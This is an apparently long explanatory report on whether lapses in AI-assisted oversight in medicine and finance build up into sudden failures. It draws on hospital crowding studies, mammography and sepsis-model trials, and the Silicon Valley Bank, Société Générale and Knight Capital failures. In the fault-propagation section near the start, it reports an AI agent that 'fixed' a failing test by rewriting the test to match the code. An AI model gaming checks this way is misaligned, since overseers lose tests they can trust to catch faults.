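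Using different AI models may not remove the risk that they fail together. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they defer to each other more under stress, but that deference increases this way is their conjecture. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models played a classic game about following the crowd. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. This suggests that AI agents imitate less than people do, although agents told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. The experiment did not test the models under stress.

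### What data would test these models?

All of these models are easy to build but hard to calibrate. A few lines of algebra can produce a threshold, and although the simulations in Nagaraj and Lee's paper closely match its formulas, they confirm only that the algebra is right. None of the thresholds in this section comes from measurements of people doing checks. Nagaraj and Lee regard calibration as largely unsolved, because an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide failure in its history, or none.

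Even good records of ordinary lapses might not be enough to predict how far lapses will spread. Suppose that a hospital traces 1,000 lapses and finds that they caused 950 more. Its best estimate of R, the average number of further lapses that each lapse directly causes, is 0.95, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.89 to 1.01. The expected length of a chain could therefore be anything from about nine lapses to infinity.

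The probability that a lapse spreads may also change after someone has measured it. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) treats the probability that a fault passes from one AI agent to another as fixed, but acknowledges that a value fitted in one setting may not hold once the agents adapt. In one episode it describes, an agent repaired a failing test by changing it to match the code, so the test could no longer catch the fault if the code was wrong. Its proposals for further work include comparing the probability before and after agents find a new use for a connection, and forecasting failures. People adapt too, and a pharmacist who knows that somebody is tracing her errors will probably check more carefully for a while.

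The explanations are also hard to tell apart. If twenty reviewers in a department skip checks in the same week, they may be copying each other, covering for an absent colleague or reacting separately to the same deadline. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about AI agents, where a hidden common cause, contagion and imitation can all produce the same pattern in the totals.

To test the models, a hospital or bank would need to record the time, the reviewer and the number of cases waiting for every check. It would also have to recheck a random sample of approved cases, because most lapses do no harm and nobody reports them. To measure how work shifts between reviewers, it would need to know who took over each reassigned case, and whether overloaded reviewers stopped work or passed on only the excess. To estimate R, it would have to record which earlier decision each reviewer had relied on or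 copied. To test Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a regulator would need to know how much each bank owes every other bank and how much each could lose through bad supervision.

Testing whether lapses spread by imitation requires an experiment. A hospital could show some randomly chosen pharmacists how often their colleagues skip a second check, while keeping everyone's workload the same. If those pharmacists then skipped more checks than the others, imitation would be the likely reason. The size of the difference would help to estimate how common skipping must be before individual pharmacists start to do it too.

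## Is AI-assisted oversight in medicine open to this kind of failure?

Hospitals already keep some of the records that researchers could use to test these ideas. They count the patients in each department every night and record who dies, so researchers can see whether care suddenly gets worse when beds run out. There is much less evidence on what happens when AI systems help with the checking, and most of it concerns single scans and diagnoses.

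### How a full hospital becomes tightly coupled

A steam boiler is manageable as long as it holds both water and steam. If it fills up with water, it behaves quite differently and becomes hard to control, and nuclear plant operators say that it has *gone solid*. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, used the phrase for hospitals with no free beds. (This is the same Rasmussen who described drift towards the boundary of safe performance.)

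In their main example, a surgical team at a large American hospital was finishing a routine operation but could not move the patient out of the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. One of the patients in recovery should have been in intensive care, but the intensive-care bed was taken by a patient well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed was taken by a man who was ready to go home, but the relative collecting him was late.

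The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each incoming surgical patient with a patient they expected to leave, and senior managers began making decisions about individual beds. In another case, a team cancelled an operation after anaesthetising the patient, because the intensive-care bed they had counted on did not come free. Staff there had got used to starting operations before a bed was available.

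Hospitals are usually loosely coupled, in Perrow's sense. If intensive care is full, a new patient can wait in the recovery room or the emergency department. Once every unit is full, patients have nowhere else to wait, and a small delay in one unit stops work in another. Cook and Rasmussen thought that this lack of slack made accidents more likely, harder to foresee and harder to recover from, although it did not cause them directly.

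They also described a kind of feedback in which staff who fear losing a bed hide it, for instance by claiming that someone is still cleaning it, or by keeping a patient in intensive care until the next one arrives from surgery. This helps their own unit but keeps the hospital full. If enough staff did this, a hospital could stay solid even after admissions had fallen, an effect called hysteresis. However, Cook and Rasmussen offered only cases and a conceptual model, without measurements.

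Better information technology may not widen the safety margin for long, because hospitals might take on more work until they have used up the gain. The technology could also make departments more dependent on one another. An AI system that speeds up reading scans or discharging patients could have both effects.

### Does care get suddenly worse when beds run out?

*Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) looked for an occupancy threshold above which more patients die, using the records of 82,280 patients at 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005 who had one of six dangerous conditions, such as a stroke or pneumonia. Occupancy made no discernible difference to deaths in the first week until 92.5% of a department's beds were full. Above that level, deaths rose quickly. About 17% of the patients had experienced such crowding, and the researchers attributed 78 deaths among them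 to it. That was one in seven of the deaths in this group, or roughly one extra death for every 180 patients exposed.

Kuntz and colleagues attribute the threshold to hospitals running out of buffers. As a department fills up, it uses its spare beds, managers call in temporary staff and cancel planned operations, and doctors and nurses work harder. When these buffers run out, staff cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress leads them to make more mistakes. The researchers call 92.5% occupancy a tipping point, but their evidence supports only a threshold, because they did not show that crowding causes further crowding. They also had to adjust for early discharges, because busy doctors send healthier patients home, which raises the death rate among those who remain even if their care is as good as before.

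Other researchers put the threshold elsewhere or describe a more gradual relation between occupancy and deaths. *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* reports that about 81% of patients survived for 40 days when intensive-care units were 70% full, much the same as at 50%, but only 78% survived when units were 80% full. *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality* found about 1.1% more deaths in English hospitals whose occupancy was five percentage points higher. *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality* says earlier research describes the relation as linear but particularly pronounced above 90%, and notes that nobody has run a prospective controlled study.

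Averages over many hospitals can hide sharp thresholds, because the combined figures will rise smoothly if each hospital has its threshold at a different occupancy. *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality* covers 102 Swiss hospitals and uses a separate cut-off for each one. These studies measured bed occupancy, not AI systems, but they make it plausible that many human checks in a hospital get worse at the same time when it is full.

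Emergency departments are an obvious place to look for feedback. *Learning from Accident and Error* (Morrison and Rudolph, 2011) applied the interruption model built from the Tenerife collision to them. Emergency physicians are interrupted about ten times an hour, and nurses more often. But Morrison and Rudolph acknowledged that nobody had yet explored whether interruptions cause crises in real emergency departments. The number of interruptions alone would also not show how close a department is to the model's tipping point.

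Morrison and Wears simulated patient flow in *Emergency Department Crowding* and found that more staff or easier access to beds made a department more resilient. AI could reduce clinicians' workload or add to it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. In some of them AI shortened reading times, while in others frequent false alarms gave clinicians more to review.

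### What do clinicians do with wrong advice?

Experiments on automation bias measure lapses one case at a time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance, making the first ten correct and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Classified correctly when the suggestion was right | Classified correctly when it was wrong |
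|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI erred on 30% of the 40 mammograms, a rate that would hardly be tolerated in real screening, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice but not how often they would get it in practice.

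Later papers report similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review, reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when an AI system missed a cancer. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which clinicians did better with correct AI recommendations and worse with incorrect ones.

Training may not be enough to keep physicians from following an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other half. Neither group worked without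 the model, so the trial does not show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone.

Physicians can also make too little use of a model. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on open-ended diagnosis, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians either failed to get GPT-4's best answers or disregarded them.

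Automation bias does not by itself create a threshold. Suppose a radiologist, like the least experienced group, errs on 20% of mammograms when the model is right and on 80% when it is wrong. Her overall error rate is 23% if the model is wrong on 5% of mammograms, and 26% if it is wrong on 10%. Each extra percentage point of model error adds 0.6 points to hers, however high the model's error rate already is. The increase would become steeper if she relied more on the model as she got busier, but neither Dratsch and colleagues nor Qazi and colleagues varied the workload.

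### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

Doctors need practice to notice that an AI system has missed something, and the system may take that practice away. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the live video, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

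If the doctors had lost some of their skill, their department had a smaller safety margin than its results with AI suggested, because they would perform worse than before if the software failed. But the study was observational, and something other than lost skill could explain its results. Critics pointed out that the centres had become much busier. Counting examinations with AI, the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Detection with AI was also only 25.3%, lower than before the software arrived, which suggests that something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have reduced detection in examinations both with and without AI.

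Randomised trials have found large benefits while the software is running. Sánchez cites one with 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another with 1,058 patients in which the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. These results don't rule out a loss of skill, since the doctors in the AI groups had the software's help.

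Vaishya and Vaish treat the decline in colonoscopy performance in the Polish study as part of a consistent pattern of lost skill. Sánchez is more cautious, calling it the result of a single before-and-after study and concluding that the evidence does not establish how much harm relying on AI does or how long it lasts. His caution seems right, because workload alone might explain the decline.

### What happened when AI took over half of the double reading?

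The best large trial of AI-assisted oversight in medicine found mostly benefits. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that high-risk mammograms went to two radiologists and the rest to one. About 90% needed only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

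This reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports. The final results appeared in 2026.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors later diagnose, either between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. If halving the human checking in a screening programme had made it less safe, interval cancers should have increased. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found slightly fewer with AI support, with a ratio between the groups of 0.88 (95% confidence interval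 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Because the interval includes 1, the result does not show that interval cancers fell.

The gain in detection is also hard to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed later as interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have appeared after the trial's follow-up, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The higher sensitivity needs the same caution, because every cancer found at screening raises it, even one that would never have caused harm.

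Results outside the trial have been similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that German screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while radiologists' workload fell by a third. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that clinics in the United States and Hungary now use such systems.

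The saving in work matters because several countries lack the experienced radiologists to sustain double reading, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports. In those countries, AI could move screening away from the point where readers can't keep up. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the operator sets the size of the saving by choosing which mammograms get a second reader. The saving helps only if the programme keeps some of the time saved free. Cook and Rasmussen quote a "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use every improvement to take on more until they are at capacity again.

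MASAI tested a working model in a well-run programme. It could not show what would happen if the model deteriorated after the programme had reassigned its second readers.

The risk also depends on when radiologists see the AI result. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing it. A high enough AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement prevents the model's mistakes from influencing the first readings, though it saves less work.

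### One product in many hospitals

The health-records company Epic supplied hundreds of American hospitals with the same model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means that it would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Sánchez uses the case to illustrate how a model's failings can go undetected in routine use.

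The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the patients in all these hospitals at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) compared the three weeks before each area's first cases with the three weeks after. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts were presumably justified, because the remaining patients were sicker. Still, the same product gave staff in many hospitals more alerts to check just as they were dealing with a new disease. The University of Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off in April 2020.

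That shared change did not cause a collapse, partly because nobody could overlook so many alerts. Staff would have found it harder to notice a model that had begun issuing too few.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so many of the faults behind them had probably been there from the start and had not built up slowly.

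None of these cases is a documented example of an entire medical service failing abruptly because lapses in AI-assisted oversight had built up. Such a failure would be more likely to come to light through a hospital inquiry or a regulator's incident files than through trials of diagnostic accuracy. About 86% of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed reported positive results, but researchers had usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom outcomes for patients or health systems. Most of those who studied trust asked clinicians about it, which would not reveal how often the clinicians skipped a check.

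### A hypothetical screening recall

In a hypothetical case with starting figures similar to MASAI's, a programme screens 100,000 women a year, of whom 800 have a detectable cancer. A triage model sends every mammogram above a certain risk score, about 10% of the total, to two radiologists, who find 90% of the cancers in that group. Each of the other mammograms goes to one radiologist, who reads it quickly because the model has marked nothing on it. Radiologists find only a quarter of the cancers in this second group.

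One March, a technician installs new software on the X-ray machines, which slightly changes the contrast of the images. The model starts scoring many cancers too low.

| Cancers per year | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to two radiologists | 680 | 560 |
| Found by two radiologists (90%) | 612 | 504 |
| Left to one radiologist | 120 | 240 |
| Found by one radiologist (25%) | 30 | 60 |
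| Total found | 642 | 564 |

The programme now misses 78 more cancers a year. The technician could have prevented this by running the raw images from old cases with known cancers through the new software and then the model. The programme's rules required this test, but the technician skipped it because the supplier had described the update as minor.

The model also sends only 7% of mammograms to two radiologists, down from 10%. That is about 135 a week instead of 190, a difference too large to be chance. An automatic alert on this share would have exposed the problem within a week or two. Instead, the manager sees that the reading is going faster and lends two radiologists to another department.

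A radiologist who recorded her own opinion before opening the model's score might find half of the cancers in her pile instead of a quarter, which would recover 60 of the 78. She is also supposed to do this under the rules, but the software lets her open the score first, and she does so on busy days.

A safety committee reviews the number of cancers the programme finds each month. It expects about 54 and now sees about 47. The monthly figure often varies by seven through chance, so no single month looks wrong. A running total would have been 39 short after six months, more than twice the usual chance variation for a six-month total, but the committee cancelled its autumn meeting.

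Nine other programmes of the same size use the same machines and the same model. Together, the ten should find about 535 cancers a month but are finding 470, a shortfall that chance would rarely produce. The supplier could have spotted the fault within a month or two by adding up the programmes' figures. A shared fault is easier to detect across many institutions than in one, if somebody collects the data.

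Eighteen months after the update, a surgeon notices that many of her new patients had a clear mammogram not long before. By then, the programme has missed about 117 extra cancers. The harm grew steadily, by six or seven missed cancers a month, without crossing any threshold.

The service fails abruptly only when the programme responds. It switches the model off and goes back to two readers for every woman, which takes 200,000 readings a year instead of 107,000. It also needs a second reading of the mammograms that only one radiologist has read since the update, about 139,500 of them. Its remaining radiologists can do only 120,000 readings a year, so the programme stops inviting women for screening altogether, and even then the rereading takes 14 months. Only about one in 500 of those mammograms contains a missed cancer, so the prevalence effect will probably cause the readers to miss some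 of those cancers again.

The last check would have been to rehearse running the programme without the model before the manager lent anyone out. This would have shown that the programme no longer had enough readers. It cannot count on borrowing radiologists after the recall, because the other nine programmes all have their own mammograms to reread. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that pooling the capacity of nearby hospitals would have prevented about a third of the deaths from overcrowding in their sample, but pooling works only if the neighbours are not overloaded at the same time.

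## Is AI-assisted oversight in finance open to this kind of failure?

Banks and brokers have failed within days or even minutes, and official investigators have later listed the warnings that came before. Three well-known cases from before the spread of modern AI each had a dominant cause. The lapses in these cases mattered less by accumulating than by leaving that cause in place.

### Silicon Valley Bank

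California's banking regulator took over Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices from examiners telling a bank to fix something. That was about three times the average for its peers, by the Federal Reserve's own comparison. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, listed all 31 in its review of the failure. Grouped by subject, they look like this:

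| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Information technology, data, cybersecurity and outside suppliers | 15 |
| Liquidity (having cash when depositors want it) | 6 |
| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 |
| Capital planning and lending | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Modelling of interest-rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Only seven of these concern the two causes of the bank's failure. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes both. The bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Rates then rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. Bonds lose value when rates rise, and the bank had removed the hedges that would have offset some of the loss. As a rough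 illustration, if bonds lose 5% of their value for each percentage point that long-term rates rise, a three-point rise cuts the value of a $98 billion portfolio by about $15 billion, nearly all of the bank's $15.5 billion of capital.

The bank's other weakness was its depositors. Over 94% of the deposits were uninsured, because they were above the $250,000 limit for government insurance or otherwise not covered, and many belonged to technology start-ups and their investors. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and the day after that they asked for another $100 billion.

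This was a tipping point driven by feedback, like the bank run described in the first section, and uninsured depositors had the most reason to run. The bank's safety margin depended on the size of its bond losses and its share of uninsured deposits, not on the number of findings. A bank with the same bonds and depositors would have been just as exposed even if it had no findings because nobody had examined it. If the 31 findings had instead been about passwords and suppliers at a bank without those weaknesses, there would probably have been no run.

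Lapses do help explain why the exposures lasted so long. Examiners reported the liquidity weaknesses in November 2021, and these were still unresolved when the run began sixteen months later. They reported the problem with interest-rate modelling only in November 2022, after most of the rise in rates. Supervisors did not downgrade the bank's overall rating until August 2022. In interviews, staff told the Federal Reserve that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, over its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

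Supervisors were also stretched. Between 2016 and 2022, American banking assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. Senior officials worried that supervisors might impose the tougher standards for banks with over $100 billion in assets early, so supervision did not intensify as the bank approached that size. Staff described a "cliff effect" when it got there. The Federal Reserve Board rated the San Francisco office's supervision of such banks "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022.

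The length of the list may even have done harm, because an examiner following up fifteen findings about technology and suppliers has less time to check what the bonds are worth. The Federal Reserve OIG concluded that examiners should have looked much harder at rising interest rates, and that supervision of large banks tended to focus on risk-management processes.

### Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at Société Générale, was supposed to keep his positions in share-index futures nearly balanced. Instead, he bet on the direction of the market and entered fictitious trades to hide it. In January 2008 the bank discovered that he held about €50 billion of futures, more than the bank's own market value. It sold them over three days in a falling market and reported a loss of €4.9 billion.

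The bank's internal inspectors later counted more than seventy alerts about Kerviel's trading between mid-2006 and January 2008. Staff in the departments that process and account for trades usually followed procedure. They asked him for an explanation and accepted his answer, even when it was implausible. The derivatives exchange Eurex also asked the bank about his trading in November 2007, without result.

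If each alert had a one in ten chance of exposing him, independently of the others, the chance that all seventy would fail was less than one in a thousand. So either each alert's chance was much lower than one in ten, or the checks shared a weakness. A shared weakness seems likely, because several departments each saw a fragment of what he was doing and relied on him to explain it, which made his word what engineers call a common cause of failure.

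All the ignored alerts concerned one fraud, and properly pursuing any of them might have ended it. The lapses accumulated, but the loss depended on how much Kerviel held and how far the market fell, not on the number of lapses reaching some limit. He was well over €1 billion in profit at the end of 2007, so a rising market in January might have kept the fraud hidden for longer.

Société Générale's loss was not a systemic failure either, since the bank raised new capital and carried on. Barings had lost far less to a trader whom nobody stopped, but it had much less capital to absorb the loss.

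### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. In the days before 1 August 2012, a technician installed new order-routing software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, programmers moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, without testing whether the function still worked. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on the old function.

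When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost about $460 million. In a 2013 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation, and that its systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the fault before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to them.

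The missed server was the main cause, but it led to the failure only because Knight had also left the old function in place, skipped the test in 2005 and reused the switch. This is close to Reason's description of latent failures, each necessary and none sufficient. It does not resemble a gradual build-up towards a limit, because there were only a handful of lapses in nine years and Knight could have kept operating with most of them indefinitely.

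The mistake threatened the firm because losses mounted so quickly. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so an automatic limit that stopped trading after five minutes might have held the loss to around $50 million. Instead, Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year.

### What happens when AI sorts the alerts

All three firms had warnings that nobody pursued far enough, and banks now use AI to sort such warnings. In anti-money-laundering work, a monitoring system raises an alert when transactions match a pattern, such as a run of cash deposits just below the reporting limit. An analyst reviews the customer's file and either closes the alert or passes it on, in which case the bank may report the customer to the authorities. Fraud teams work in a similar way but may have only seconds to stop a payment.

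Most alerts don't lead to a report of suspicious activity. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking lobby group, 19 banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 such reports, or one for every 25 alerts. This is only a rough measure of false alarms, because one report can cover several alerts and a report doesn't prove a crime. Still, an analyst who finds something worth reporting in one file out of 25, like the observers who searched for rare targets, will tend to miss some of the suspicious files.

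A model that ranks alerts can help an analyst by making genuine cases less rare among those she reviews. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts a month, of which 400 are genuine, and its analysts miss 23% of genuine cases when these make up 4% of the alerts they review and 16% when they make up about 10%, roughly in line with the laboratory results. The bank then lets a model close the 6,000 lowest-scoring alerts. Later, launderers learn which patterns the model flags and change their methods.

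| Per month | No model | Model works well | Launderers have adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysts read | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Genuine cases among them | 400 | 380 | 280 |
| Genuine cases analysts miss | 92 | 61 | 45 |
| Genuine cases the model closes | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Total missed | 92 | 81 | 165 |

At first the bank does 60% less reading and misses fewer criminals. After the launderers adapt, it misses twice as many, yet the analysts' workload has not changed and they make fewer mistakes than before. Their manager would find out only by having someone read a random sample of the alerts the model closed. In a sample of 200, she should expect four genuine cases, up from fewer than one.

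The extra harm in this example grows with the number of cases the model wrongly closes, with no threshold at which it suddenly jumps. It is hard to say how closely real banks resemble the example. They rarely publish how often their analysts wrongly close an alert, and often they can't know, because a laundered payment that everyone overlooks may not show up later the way a missed tumour does. Finance has no well-known counterpart to the mammography trials, in which researchers could count the cancers that each method of reading missed.

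In lending, a model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and the bank either follows the score automatically or gives it to a loan officer. If the officer approves loans on the score alone and the model underestimates the risk, she and the bank may not find out until borrowers stop paying, perhaps years later in a recession. Meanwhile, the bad loans accumulate on the balance sheet. This accumulation comes closer to the fixed limit described in the first section.

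Trade surveillance software raises alerts about patterns such as orders that a trader places only to cancel, and a compliance officer decides which alerts to investigate. An AI model could connect alerts that go to different departments. It might have made Kerviel a top priority for investigation, but it is hard to be sure without knowing how many alerts his honest colleagues set off.

### How much authority firms give to AI

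The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of the firms used AI and 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Most agents gave recommendations to people, who made the decisions. Fewer than 10% of firms used agents, or planned to use them, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

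Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that most of its detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, and that the results do not describe the whole sector. Firms also reported who holds authority, not how often staff reject an agent's recommendations. An agent with no authority can still in effect decide nearly every case if the person reviewing its recommendations nearly always accepts them.

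The survey shows how a single problem could affect many firms at once. Of the relationships firms reported with suppliers of AI models through programming interfaces, 54% were with the three largest suppliers. For cloud and computing companies, the top three accounted for 79%. Firms described many of the cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for ending them.

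The FCA also found that some firms using AI share habits that hurt Knight. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms added governance only after deploying an AI system, or did not adapt their monitoring when the system changed.

### The Bank of England and its critics

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, named four areas to watch: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. A year later it judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the system, but that the risks would probably grow, perhaps rapidly.

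The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a passive "wait and see" approach. It asked the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed around AI, and asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would put them under the regulators' direct oversight. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), pointing to the Bank's surveys, guidance on model risk and meetings with firms. She said the Bank was already analysing AI scenarios and would include them in its wider stress testing.

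Breeden answers the charge of inactivity better than the charge of slowness. The regime for critical third parties had existed for over a year, and she confirmed that the government had not designated any. Most of the work she listed was monitoring and consultation, which would help the Bank notice a problem but would not by itself limit one.

Three months later, Breeden (2026) took a more urgent tone in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. She said that advances in AI that spring had surprised the Bank, that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic".

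Arithmetic supports Breeden's view. A person who spends one minute on each payment can check 480 in an eight-hour day. If a bank's agents make a million payments a day, the bank would need more than 2,000 people to check them all, and each would be looking for something very rare. Breeden suggested that more sophisticated governance might be necessary, but did not say what should replace the human check.

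Breeden was also concerned that trading agents might respond in the same way to the same event and worsen a fall in prices. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of agents could cause such herding. She described these experiments as in progress and gave no results. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

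The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, said that recent incidents had shown how difficult it was to control both single agents and groups of them, and that shared technology and suppliers were tying the financial system more closely together. According to Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the report also concluded from recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services that financial institutions should avoid depending on a single provider of critical software.

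### Could AI agents all sell at once?

Automated rules have made investors sell together before. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, notes that when share prices crashed in October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion of shares managed by formulas that sold when prices fell. In August 2007, funds that traded on mathematical models and held similar positions also sold together. Kohli built a simulation to test whether AI agents that manage money for ordinary clients could all sell at once too.

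Each simulated agent reads the market, forms a view of 20 shares, adjusts its client's portfolio and runs a risk check every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten halve their holdings after a client has lost 15%. Their sales lower prices, which can trigger more sales. If an initial fall of Δp leads to further selling that lowers prices by a fraction κ of it, and the same happens in each later round, then

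total fall = Δp / (1 − κ)

This is the branching formula again, with κ in place of R, so nothing limits the fall once κ reaches 1.

In Kohli's main simulation, however, the cascade slows as it grows. Studies of real trading suggest that the effect of a large order on the price grows with the square root of its size, so selling four times as much lowers the price only about twice as far. Each additional sale in a cascade therefore moves the price less than the one before. Kohli found no critical level of adoption within the range tested. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trading pushed the market down by at least 0.6% when they managed 1% of its value, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%.

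When Kohli assumed instead that price falls were proportional to sales and that every agent followed the automated rules, the effect grew much faster, from 3.1% at a 5% share to 10.5% at a 20% share. Whether this market has a threshold therefore depends heavily on how prices respond to very large sales, which is hard to observe because such sales are rare.

The damage also depended on the kind of crisis. Kohli replayed real price histories with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, on top of a fall of about 40%. They did not deepen the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and had started buying again before the lowest point. In ordinary times, even a 15% share raised annual volatility only from 19.5% to 19.7%, so a supervisor who watched volatility would have had no warning.

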